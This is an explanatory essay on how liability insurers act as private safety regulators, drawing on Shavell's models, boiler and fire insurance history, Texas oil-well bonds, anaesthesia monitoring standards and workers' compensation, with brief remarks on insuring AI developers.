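# Insurers as private safety regulators, and what changes when governments carry their own risk

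## What is liability insurance, and what does it mean to go without it?

Liability insurance pays the compensation that its buyer owes to other people after an accident, whereas fire or health insurance covers the buyer's own losses. Drivers, doctors, railways and the operators of nuclear plants carry it, and in the United States it pays most of what accident victims collect. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) puts the insurers' share at more than 90 per cent in 1990, or about $61 billion out of $65 billion.

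Whoever pays for accidents has a reason to want fewer of them. Legal scholars have a theory, called regulation by insurance, that insurers reduce harm by charging more for danger, inspecting their customers and attaching conditions to cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets the theory a demanding test. Firms must take more care with insurance than they would under the threat of lawsuits alone, even though a policy covers part of the bill. Much depends on the underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Large companies and governments can do without an underwriter, which raises the question of which pressures towards safety they lose and which remain. The same question now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models, and to states with AI programmes of their own.

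### One accident, from the injury to the payment

On 6 July 2013 a runaway train with nobody aboard crashed into Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec. Its cargo of crude oil exploded and 47 people died. Bereaved families, injured people, owners of wrecked property and the public bodies facing an enormous cleanup all had claims against the train's operator, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway.

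Whether a claim succeeds depends on the liability rule, and two rules matter most. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than courts require. Shavell compares the two with a simple model in which an accident would cause damage of 100 and the injurer can make it less likely by spending on care.

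| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of an accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Average accident loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost to society | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care prevents more accidents, but it costs 3 more and reduces accident losses by only 2. A strictly liable injurer pays the full cost in the bottom row, and so chooses moderate care out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the courts have set their standard at moderate care, the injurer would pay 3 to meet the standard and 15 to ignore it, and so makes the same choice. When a careful injurer has an accident anyway, the injurer bears the loss under strict liability, while the victim bears it under negligence. Negligence also requires the courts to work out how much care was worth taking.

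If the claim succeeds, the injurer owes damages, normally equal to the victim's loss. Few claims reach a verdict. Shavell reports that more than 95 per cent of American cases settle. Most of the money for Lac-Mégantic's victims also came from a settlement.

The insurer pays only at this point. The railway had already paid a premium, the price of the policy. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, describes this price as "reflecting expectation of loss". Several terms of the contract determine how much of the damages the insurer must cover.

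The policyholder usually pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible. Railways often self-insure a larger portion in the same way. Weeks after a 2013 rail disaster in Quebec, the Canadian Transportation Agency, which regulates railways, let the company keep running trains for a short period once it had shown proof of insurance. The agency also required evidence that the railway had the money to cover its self-insured portion, according to Claims Journal's *Canada Allows Railway Behind Disaster to Operate* (2013).

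A policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. The Portland Press Herald found in the railway's court filings that the company's limit was $25 million for bodily injury, property damage, firefighting and environmental cleanup combined. A second policy appeared to cover only locomotives and wagons.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. According to a State of Connecticut glossary, most marine cargo policies exclude capture, seizure and acts of war, and a shipper who wants that protection buys a separate war-risk policy. Exclusions matter a great deal in general business policies, because these cover every business liability they do not exclude.

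The insurer can pass on some of its risk by buying reinsurance, in which a second insurer takes on part of the possible loss in return for part of the premium.

The damage at Lac-Mégantic far exceeded the railway's policy limit. The railway filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States and Canada, admitting that it owed more than its assets, including expected insurance money (The Narwhal, *Rail company declares bankruptcy after Lac-Mégantic derailment*). In October 2015 a bankruptcy judge in Maine approved a settlement fund of C$446 million (Petroleum News, *Lac-Megantic fund approved*, 2015). The railway's own policy could have supplied less than a tenth of that. Other companies that the victims had sued, including Irving Oil, General Electric and Shell, agreed to contribute (Insurance Journal, *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims’ Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail*, 2015). The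 fund still fell well short of the damage. Insurance Insider's *MMA cover insufficient for +C$1bn Canada train crash* cited an expected total above C$1 billion, with the federal and provincial governments paying a large part.

### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. This leaves victims without full compensation, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) pointed out that it also affects the injurer's behavior before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Any harm beyond the injurer's assets therefore has no effect on the injurer's choices.

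Suppose a strictly liable firm with assets of 30 faces the accident in the table, which would do damage of 100, and care costs it effort rather than cash. With no care, its average loss is 15 per cent of 30, or 4.5. Moderate care brings its total cost to 6, made up of 3 in effort and an average loss of 3, and high care brings it to 8.4. The firm therefore takes no care, although the law holds it liable for every accident it causes. Moderate care is worthwhile for the firm only if it has assets of 60 or more. In symbols, if x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and L the loss, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)L, but a firm with assets y, smaller than L, chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)y.

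A negligence rule reduces the problem, as Shavell showed in the same article, because a firm that meets the standard of care is not liable. In the example, the firm with assets of 30 would spend 3 on due care to avoid an average loss of 4.5. A firm with assets below 20 would not take due care under either rule.

Trout credits T. Randolph Beard with an exception to Shavell's argument. When precautions cost money, a firm close to insolvency pays for them partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect. This lowers the firm's own cost of safety, and it may even buy too much. The exception applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, not less severe, and it weakens as accidents become rarer, so Shavell's original argument still holds for rare catastrophes. Trout also reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental damage.

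Even a large firm can have too few assets to cover the harm it could cause. Shavell's example was an electric utility with a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. A smaller example is the fertilizer company in West, Texas, where ammonium nitrate detonated in April 2013, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2021). The company had $1 million of liability cover. The board's chairman thought the cost could reach $230 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Companies like West Fertilizer should carry ample liability coverage* (2013). Business Insurance (2016) reported that one insurer had declined to renew the firm's policies some years earlier, and that the firm continued operating with thin cover from elsewhere.

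A firm in this position also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against the $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium would pay for debt that bankruptcy would have wiped out anyway. The firms whose incentives most need correcting are therefore among the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily, which is the main economic case for making it compulsory. In 2013, Canada already required railways to have adequate insurance in order to operate. It later set minimum amounts that depend on how much dangerous cargo a railway carries. The Canadian Transportation Agency's *Insurance Requirements for Federally Regulated Freight Railway Companies* gives the minimum for one category of railways hauling crude oil and toxic goods as $125 million at first and $250 million later.

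However, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful. Shavell imagines a firm with $100,000 that could cause $1 million of harm and could cut the chance of it by one percentage point for $5,000. Without insurance, the precaution saves the firm only $1,000 on average, so the firm skips it. With compulsory full cover and an insurer that can see the precaution, the firm's premium falls by $10,000, so it goes ahead. If the insurer cannot see the precaution, the firm saves nothing by taking it, a weaker incentive than it had without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concluded that the requirement improves care where insurers can observe it and reduces care where they cannot.

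### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. People have worried about it for as long as liability insurance has existed. In the early nineteenth century many people thought such insurance immoral, some countries forbade it until the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union banned it completely. The NAIC's glossary still describes moral hazard as a personality trait. Economists use the term for an effect of incentives, which influences decent people too and grows with the amount of cover.

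Shavell's main example is a firm that might owe $1 million for a fire. A precaution costing $10,000 would cut the chance of the fire from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the precaution is a set of fire extinguishers, the insurer can inspect them and take $40,000 off the premium, so the firm buys them. Training staff to handle flammable materials is much harder to check. A fully insured firm has no financial reason to pay for the training, so the insurer must assume a 5 per cent risk and charge $50,000.

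Insurers usually address this problem by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If the policy pays only $600,000, the firm still has $400,000 of its own at stake. Spending $10,000 on training now saves it 4 per cent of that, or $16,000 on average, so it trains its staff. The risk drops to 1 per cent, and the premium for the smaller policy is only $6,000. Real policies do this through deductibles and limits, though imperfectly. If the training had cost $20,000, the firm would have skipped it, even though it would have prevented $40,000 of harm on average.

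Shavell still thinks that liability insurance generally does more good than harm, because a policy that made its holder much more dangerous would carry a premium that few would pay. The argument is persuasive for firms that can meet their debts, but Shavell makes an explicit exception for those that cannot.

Besides moral hazard, which concerns how customers behave once they are insured, insurers face adverse selection, in which people at higher risk seek more cover than people at lower risk. Suppose that half the firms in a trade run a 5 per cent chance of the million-dollar fire and half run a 1 per cent chance, and that the insurer cannot tell them apart. It has to charge each firm about $30,000 to break even. The safer firms, whose average loss is only $10,000, may well drop out, and the insurer must then charge the rest $50,000. Insurers respond to both problems with inspections, safety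 conditions and refusals to insure, and so come to resemble regulators.

### Four ways to bear a risk

A firm that buys liability insurance pays another company to take on the risk. The insurer has its own money at stake, and it can raise the price or refuse coverage before anyone gets hurt.

A firm can instead insure itself, either by paying for losses out of its own funds or through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that Google and Microsoft already use captives and argues that captives lack the independence to act as a real check. Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance market and so has an interest in making this argument, but it seems sound, because a captive's underwriters answer to the firm whose risks they judge, even if the captive keeps careful accounts and sets money aside.

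An industry can also share its losses through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The policyholders pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others operate. Trout rates mutuals well above captives as private regulators because no single member controls the board. Insurers can pool their capital too, in a joint underwriting association. American nuclear operators use both forms. As Trout concedes, a very large loss is still large for each firm when only a few share it, so the safety benefit comes mainly from the members' oversight of one another.

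The remaining way is for a state to pay from public funds. It sometimes pays for someone else's accident, as in Quebec, and firms that expect such a rescue have one more reason to neglect the worst outcomes. A state may also pay for its own accidents. Because it can tax, it is hardly ever judgment-proof in the ordinary sense, so Shavell's argument does not carry over directly. The problem is instead that taxpayers bear the loss, while the officials who decide how much care to take seldom pay any of it and have not been quoted a price for the risk beforehand by any outsider.

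Shavell lists several remedies for weak incentives that need no insurer: minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and liability for whoever controls the injurer. For a private firm, someone outside the firm has to impose each of these. But a state that carries its own risk writes its own safety rules and appoints the people who enforce them, and under sovereign immunity its victims can sue only where it has consented.

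## How can an insurer make its customers safer?

Insurers developed many of their safety methods in response to nineteenth-century boiler explosions and city fires. Boiler explosions killed 710 people in Britain in the 1860s, according to parliamentary figures in Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Many owners did not understand their equipment, and some workers put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure.

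### Inspection, price and refusal

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn set up an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers for a £2 joining fee and 30 shillings a year per boiler. It sold no insurance, so it lost nothing if a boiler burst after its inspector had passed it. Some steam users disliked this, and from 1859 rival companies sold inspection and insurance together. The association's committee replied with the moral hazard objection, that insurance would "induce a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded". But its members were leaving for the insurers, and in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance.

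The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866. According to the company's own history, its founders expected inspection to make boilers safer, and insurance to give owners a reason to inspect and some assurance that the inspector had done the job well.

Inspection became the main expense of the business. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from about 1916, Fitch put it at roughly half of premium income. Over ten years inspectors had found 1.69 million defects and classed just over a tenth of them as dangerous. The list for 1915 includes 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Fitch argued that an insurer that economised on inspection risked losing far more in claims. That argument holds only if the claims are large enough to matter. In Britain steam users often insured their boilers for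 a token sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and Bartrip notes that insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not bother to inspect.

Inspection also lets an insurer charge each customer for the danger that customer creates. In its early years the Hartford company charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, depending on the boiler pressure. A plant with $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at eighty pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. Fire insurers later priced in much more detail. *Fire Insurance in the United States* (Baranoff, 2008) reports that from the 1880s local boards of insurance agents inspected buildings and drew up rating charts. Some boards charged owners extra for specific defects, such as missing fire doors, and rewarded them for improvements. An owner could then compare the cost of a fire door with the reduction in the premium.

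An insurer can refuse to cover a customer who is too dangerous to insure at any price. How much this improves safety depends on whether the customer can carry on without cover. The chairman of Britain's National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the company had no power to condemn a bad boiler and could only decline to renew the policy. Some owners had gone on using boilers that the company had rejected, at times with disastrous results. Refusal has much more effect where people need insurance to do something else. Logue (2015) points out in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that most Americans cannot get a mortgage without home insurance or legally drive without liability cover, and that some professions are hard to practise without a policy.

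### Conditions, deductibles and disputed claims

Instead of refusing a customer, an insurer can set conditions for coverage. Until recently, cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and similar failures, relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. According to Trout, they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have largely agreed on a few precautions that every customer must take. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

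Deductibles leave the first part of the loss with the customer, as at Lac-Mégantic. Early boiler policies used a cruder method, covering a fixed sum on each boiler, for a long time about $5,000 on average, and leaving the owner to bear any damage beyond it.

Scholars disagree about whether deductibles count as a tool for making customers safer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance, so an insurer deserves little credit for the care it produces. Trout partly agrees but replies that even a small payment can change behavior by more than its size would suggest. Trout's evidence includes the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American study that gave families health plans with different copayments. The study measured how much medical care people used, which is different from how carefully a company runs a factory.

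After an accident, the insurer can still contest the claim. Car insurers' adjusters usually decide fault by simple presumptions, for example that a driver is to blame for hitting the car in front or for a collision while turning left across oncoming traffic. These presumptions give drivers clearer rules than the courts' general standard of reasonable care.

An insurer can also check whether customers told the truth when they applied. Verifying every application would be expensive, so insurers accept most answers and look closely only at customers who later make a claim. If a customer gave a false answer that mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing, which gives applicants a reason to be honest. This power also gives unscrupulous insurers a reason to ask vague questions and look for mistakes after a claim, so courts have to police its use.

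### Research, codes and lobbying

Some precautions depend on knowledge that no single customer would pay to produce. In 1893 a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected electrical installations at the World's Fair in Chicago, which nobody had much experience with. The following year he opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional organisations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, and its mark, the letters UL in a circle, still certifies that a product has passed its safety tests.

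American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well each protects the people inside. The ratings help buyers choose safer cars and put pressure on manufacturers, who are not the insurers' customers, to build them.

Research of this kind often becomes a code, a written standard for how to build or operate something. The Hartford company drew up boiler specifications in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The insurer later contributed to the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. More than 100 countries now use that code, as Operations Engineer reported in *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014).

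In fire insurance, the main author of safety standards was the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an industry body founded in 1866 to fix prices. After two attempts at price-fixing collapsed, it turned in 1877 to fire prevention and statistics. It published a model construction code for houses and graded towns on their fire defenses, so a private insurers' body was judging how well governments did their work. Its inspectors kept out of city politics and followed a written schedule, according to FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*. Canada still grades communities with a descendant of that schedule, according to Fire Underwriters Survey's *The Grading Schedule*.

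Insurers can also ask the state to require a precaution for everyone. American car insurers lobbied for a law requiring airbags in new cars, which would reduce injuries no matter which company insured the driver.

British boiler insurers, by contrast, lobbied against government inspection of boilers. When a bill to introduce it came before Parliament in 1869, directors of one insurer travelled to London to talk to MPs, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it without a debate. Bartrip thinks pressure from the private inspection bodies was probably the reason. Those companies sold inspection, and a state inspectorate would have competed with them. The airbag law did not threaten anything that car insurers sold. An insurer's support for stricter law therefore seems to depend on how the law would affect its sales as well as its claims.

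### Can insurers do this better than a government agency?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can make their customers safer in many areas. They go beyond the existing idea that insurers influence safety, claiming that insurers sometimes regulate it better than the public bodies responsible for it.

The case for insurers as safety regulators starts with information. Anyone who sets safety rules has to know how people behave and what each precaution achieves. Courts learn only what the two sides present, and most disputes settle before trial. Agencies often inspect a small sample of what they regulate, and their officials do not earn more for regulating well. Insurers already collect this information because they need it to price policies.

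Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a danger, and may go out of business, while an agency can carry on with poor data because it does not pay for the accidents. In a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer can take customers from its rivals by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it, and lowering its price by more than the precaution costs.

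Their last main argument is that an agency usually sets one standard for everybody, whereas an insurer can offer a choice with prices attached. Suppose sprinklers take $8,000 off the premium of any warehouse, and installing them costs $3,000 in a new building and $20,000 in an old one. A legal requirement would make both owners install them, but with the discount only the owner of the new building would, and the other would pay a higher premium for the greater risk. Economists call a charge like this a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to other people.

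Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers are not always the better regulators, because profit and the public interest can diverge. One reason is that an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. Most American states let injured people claim against the driver who was at fault, but some limit such claims and leave each driver's own insurer to pay. An insurer in those states has little reason to discourage heavy vehicles, which protect its customers but do more damage to everyone else.

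The history of fire insurance also fits poorly with the argument from competition. Baranoff writes that competing companies in the mid-nineteenth century based their prices on short-term costs and could not pay claims after a great fire. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of them. Detailed inspection and rating came only when local agents formed cartels that shared data and fixed prices, and many states then passed laws against the cartels. Competition may reward an insurer that finds a cheap precaution for this year's customers, but an insurer that charges enough to cover a once-in-a-generation disaster can lose business to rivals that charge less.

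### When insurance reduces harm overall

These tools all work against a problem that insurance itself creates, so showing that insurers use them does not show that customers end up safer. Trout's simple model of this balance begins with an ideal case in which firms have full information, can pay any damages and act sensibly on both. Such firms already take the right amount of care, so no insurer could improve on it.

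The model then adds the reasons real firms fall short of that ideal. Some are judgment-proof, some expect the government to rescue them, some are racing a competitor, and some have founders who are too optimistic about rare disasters. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, mostly in proportion to the policy limit, while the insurer's efforts raise it again. Insurance reduces harm overall only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so even an insurer that inspects diligently can make things worse.

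Insurers therefore have the most to offer where other pressures on a firm are weakest. Trout expects little from them when a product injures the people who buy it, because a dangerous product also loses sales. A nuclear meltdown or an oil spill harms people who aren't customers, so they can't respond by buying less. Similarly, making one house fire-resistant protects the houses around it, but the owner gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers most of the street does benefit, because it receives fewer claims from all those houses.

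A liability insurer saves money when its customer legally owes less, and hiding evidence of negligence can reduce what the customer owes. Trout therefore favors strict liability for the worst risks, because it leaves less to argue about in court and makes real precautions the better investment.

Trout does not try to measure these forces. The model identifies what to look for in a given industry, and whether insurance makes customers safer there depends on evidence of how insurers have behaved. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in the argument but did not fund the paper. The model applies equally to cases in which insurance does harm.

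### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $1 billion of assets runs a plant that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. A precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The average yearly loss would fall from $50 million to $25 million, so society would save $25 million a year by spending $5 million.

The firm gets much less of this gain. Without insurance it can lose only its $1 billion, so cutting the chance of that by 0.05 percentage points is worth $0.5 million a year to it. The table shows the effect of adding policies of different sizes, assuming for simplicity that a premium priced to the risk equals the insurer's average payout.

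| | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving on the premium | Does the firm act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | none | none | none | No |
| $2bn limit, priced to the risk | $2m | $1m | $1m | No |
| $20bn limit, priced to the risk | $20m | $10m | $10m | Yes |
| $20bn limit, flat premium | $20m | $20m | none | No |

The firm's own $0.5 million belongs in every row because, even with $20 billion of cover, an accident this large would leave it owing $30 billion and bankrupt it. When the two amounts are added, the firm gains $1.5 million from the precaution under the smaller policy and $10.5 million under the larger one. It would start to take the precaution at a policy limit of about $9 billion.

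Moral hazard appears in the example once the plant can also have smaller accidents. An uninsured firm would lose everything in a $1 billion accident, so it has a strong reason to prevent one. With a $20 billion policy and a flat premium, it would lose nothing. The policy does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, and it removes much of the firm's reason to prevent smaller accidents.

A higher policy limit also gives the insurer more reason to make the customer safer. Once it has sold the $20 billion policy, the insurer gains $10 million a year if the customer takes the precaution. It could make the precaution a condition of cover, or even pay for it, and still profit. With a $2 billion limit it gains only $1 million, which would not pay for the precaution and might not pay for much inspection. The Victorian insurers who did not inspect boilers with £100 policies made the same calculation.

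Like other judgment-proof firms, this one would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay $20 million a year when its own average loss is only $1 million. A law would have to require the policy, and insurers would have to be willing to put $20 billion at risk.

Pricing also has to be accurate. If inspectors could detect only a quarter of the precaution's effect, the $20 billion policy would take $2.5 million off the premium, and the firm would again skip the precaution. The saving on the premium equals the policy limit times the reduction in the chance of an accident times the share of that reduction that the premium reflects. The firm therefore has little or no reason to take care if the limit is very small or the premium ignores its precautions.

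## When has insurance reduced harm, and when has it failed to?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's doubt about deductibles is part of a wider critique of regulation by insurance, which they published in 2022. They were responding to a run of proposals to make people insure against police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and harm from AI. They accept that insurers inspect customers, vary prices and attach conditions, but argue that insurers mostly do so to restore the care that insurance itself has discouraged. They call this damage control and doubt that insurers can often go beyond it.

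Testing their claim requires comparing insured firms with similar uninsured ones. Researchers rarely can, because firms that choose to buy insurance differ from the rest in many other ways. A law that requires a whole industry to get coverage by a fixed date comes much closer to an experiment, and Texas passed one for its oil and gas producers in 2001.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

An old oil or gas well can pollute groundwater and leak methane until somebody plugs it. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Many Texas producers were too small to pay that for more than a few wells. Around 2000, three-fifths of the state's producers had revenue below about $250,000 a year, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000.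 A producer that small could run its wells until they were worthless, go bankrupt and leave them to the state.

The new law extended an older, partial rule and required every producer to hold a bond, which is a financial company's guarantee to pay for damage that the producer fails to pay for. Issuers charged according to each producer's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains. Unlike an ordinary liability insurer, a bond issuer can normally reclaim the money from the producer, so the producer keeps a stake in avoiding damage and moral hazard is smaller.

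In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower (2019) used the timing of the rule to isolate its effect. Producers had to renew their licences every year in a month assigned by the state regulator, and each needed the bond from its first renewal after the start of March 2002. Producers could not choose when the rule would reach them, so for a year Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them.

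Many small producers left the industry. About 9 per cent of all producers went out of business in the year before the rule, and nearly 15 per cent in the year it took effect. The share rose from 16.5 to 28 per cent among the smallest fifth and stayed at 7 per cent among the largest fifth. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* details the environmental results, which are large. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent per lease, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69 per cent per active drilling rig. Departing producers left about 16 orphan wells (wells with no solvent owner to plug them) a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it.

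Texas might have become safer anyway, so Boomhower also compared the changes with those in neighboring Louisiana. That comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent and left the estimates for departures and orphan wells about the same. The evidence on violations and blowouts is still weaker, because Boomhower dates both improvements from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before the requirement applied to anyone. Producers may have cleaned up early to get a better price, but the data cannot prove it. Boomhower did check every other rule that the regulator changed in those two years and found mostly procedural amendments.

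The bond companies got these results largely by charging more and refusing the worst producers, without supervising any drilling. Many small producers cut their output, those with the worst environmental records left, and larger, cleaner firms took over most of the production. Large producers, which could already pay for their accidents, committed about as many violations as before. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this pattern. It is hard to describe the bonds as correcting the effects of earlier insurance, because the producers had no comparable cover before.

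However, a producer can also escape the cost of an old well by selling it to a firm with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-revenue wells changed hands most often and tended to go to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than an unsold one. Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small firm with low costs can run a low-revenue well profitably. But in 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

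### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for 12 per cent of malpractice payouts. The hospitals and doctors had their own captive insurer, the Controlled Risk Insurance Company. Pandya, Majid and Desai, in *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*, credit the company with leading the effort to bring the cost down.

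The insurer took the problem to the nine heads of anaesthesia, who set up a committee under the anaesthetist John Eichhorn. *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* (Eichhorn, 2024) describes how the committee read every anaesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984. In most of the catastrophes, nobody had noticed in time that the patient was not breathing properly. The committee wrote rules for watching patients during surgery, and Harvard made them compulsory on 1 July 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a broader national version in October 1986.

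One of the rules required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the operation, at a time when some anaesthetists still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, explains that the committees chose the word "standards" over "guidelines" because a doctor who ignored a standard and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court.

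Insurers elsewhere gave discounts for following the rules. In 1987 a joint underwriting association that insured doctors in Massachusetts agreed to charge less to anaesthetists who followed the national standards and used two new monitors, the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. From July 1988 participating anaesthetists could pay about $16,200 a year instead of $24,268.

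Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that the association had received six to eight claims a year since 1975 for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. It received another six in the second half of 1987, none involving an anaesthetist in the scheme. Over the next 26 months it received two, and investigators traced one of those to faulty equipment.

Harvard's record improved just as sharply. Eichhorn reports that catastrophic accidents fell more than fivefold, to almost none, and that anaesthetists' premiums fell by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. At St. Paul, a large malpractice insurer, anaesthesia's share of the total cost of claims fell from about 11 per cent to 3.6 per cent, while its share of the number of claims did not change. The APSF Newsletter's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* inferred that the typical injury had become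 less severe.

Falling premiums are good evidence that anaesthesia became safer, because insurers are unlikely to cut prices unless they expect to pay out less. They are much weaker evidence of the cause, because the new monitors, a television documentary about anaesthesia deaths and a wave of lawsuits all arrived in the same few years. There was no control group, and Eichhorn, who helped to write the rules and so has a stake in their success, argues that one would have been unethical. In *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (1989), Holzer, the Harvard insurer's vice president, credited the profession's safety campaign but admitted to doing so "without benefit of scientific analysis".

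Evidence on the monitors themselves is mixed. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers examined insurers' closed-claim files and judged which accidents better monitoring could have prevented. They concluded that the oximeter and capnograph together might have prevented 93 per cent of those preventable accidents. Reviewers who know how a case ended may well overrate what a warning would have achieved. Randomized trials avoid that problem, and *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of them in which oximeters reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Deaths under anaesthesia are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on them.

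The discounts may have mattered less than the claims files. An insurer in Colorado issued safety guidelines without requiring or paying anyone to follow them, and its anaesthesia claims also fell. Insurers had records of many rare accidents, which no single hospital had, and doctors learned from them what was killing their patients.

Harvard's case also complicates Trout's low opinion of captives, since the university's captive started one of the best-known safety reforms in medicine. But that captive needed to change how individual doctors behaved, and the hospitals that co-owned it wanted lower costs and could impose rules. A captive is in a much weaker position when the danger comes from decisions by its owner's leaders.

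### Workplace injuries

Workers' compensation pays employees for injuries at work, regardless of who was at fault, and employers fund it through insurance premiums. Many systems use experience rating, which adjusts each employer's premium according to whether its claims cost more or less than the average for its industry. *Experience rating*, from the Institute for Work & Health in Canada, describes this adjustment as an incentive to prevent injuries.

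Trout counts workers' compensation as a success for insurers. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945. But machinery also improved in those years, and there was a depression and a world war, so the national figures don't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

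One test of the incentive compares large and small firms. A large firm's premium usually depends more on its own claims, so it loses more from each injury when benefits rise. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* applies this test to 25 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1979. Higher benefits were associated with a smaller increase in injuries in industries with larger firms, as the theory predicts, although the result was weaker on a second measure.

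Experience rating depends on claims, which an employer can reduce without preventing any injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study of insurance premiums on farms by Rautiainen and colleagues. Claims fell, but claims for injuries that kept someone off work for 30 days or more did not. Underreporting would produce this pattern, because minor injuries are easier to leave unreported than serious ones. The review concludes that there is limited evidence for an effect of economic incentives on accidents, somewhere between little and moderate.

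Canadian evidence raises the same doubt about whether fewer claims mean fewer injuries. The Institute for Work & Health (2016) compared experience rating in Ontario and British Columbia and found that claims fell more in Ontario but stayed down longer in British Columbia. It also noted that some employers respond to experience rating by managing the cost of claims. Another of the institute's studies found that injured workers in British Columbia often did not file claims. Boomhower's Texas results are less vulnerable to this problem because they rely on state inspectors' records and abandoned wells, which a producer cannot hide by discouraging claims.

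### Cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades. Daniel Schwarcz, Abraham's co-author, and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think insurers have done little to make these customers more secure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) describes how each of the tools that worked elsewhere failed in cyber insurance.

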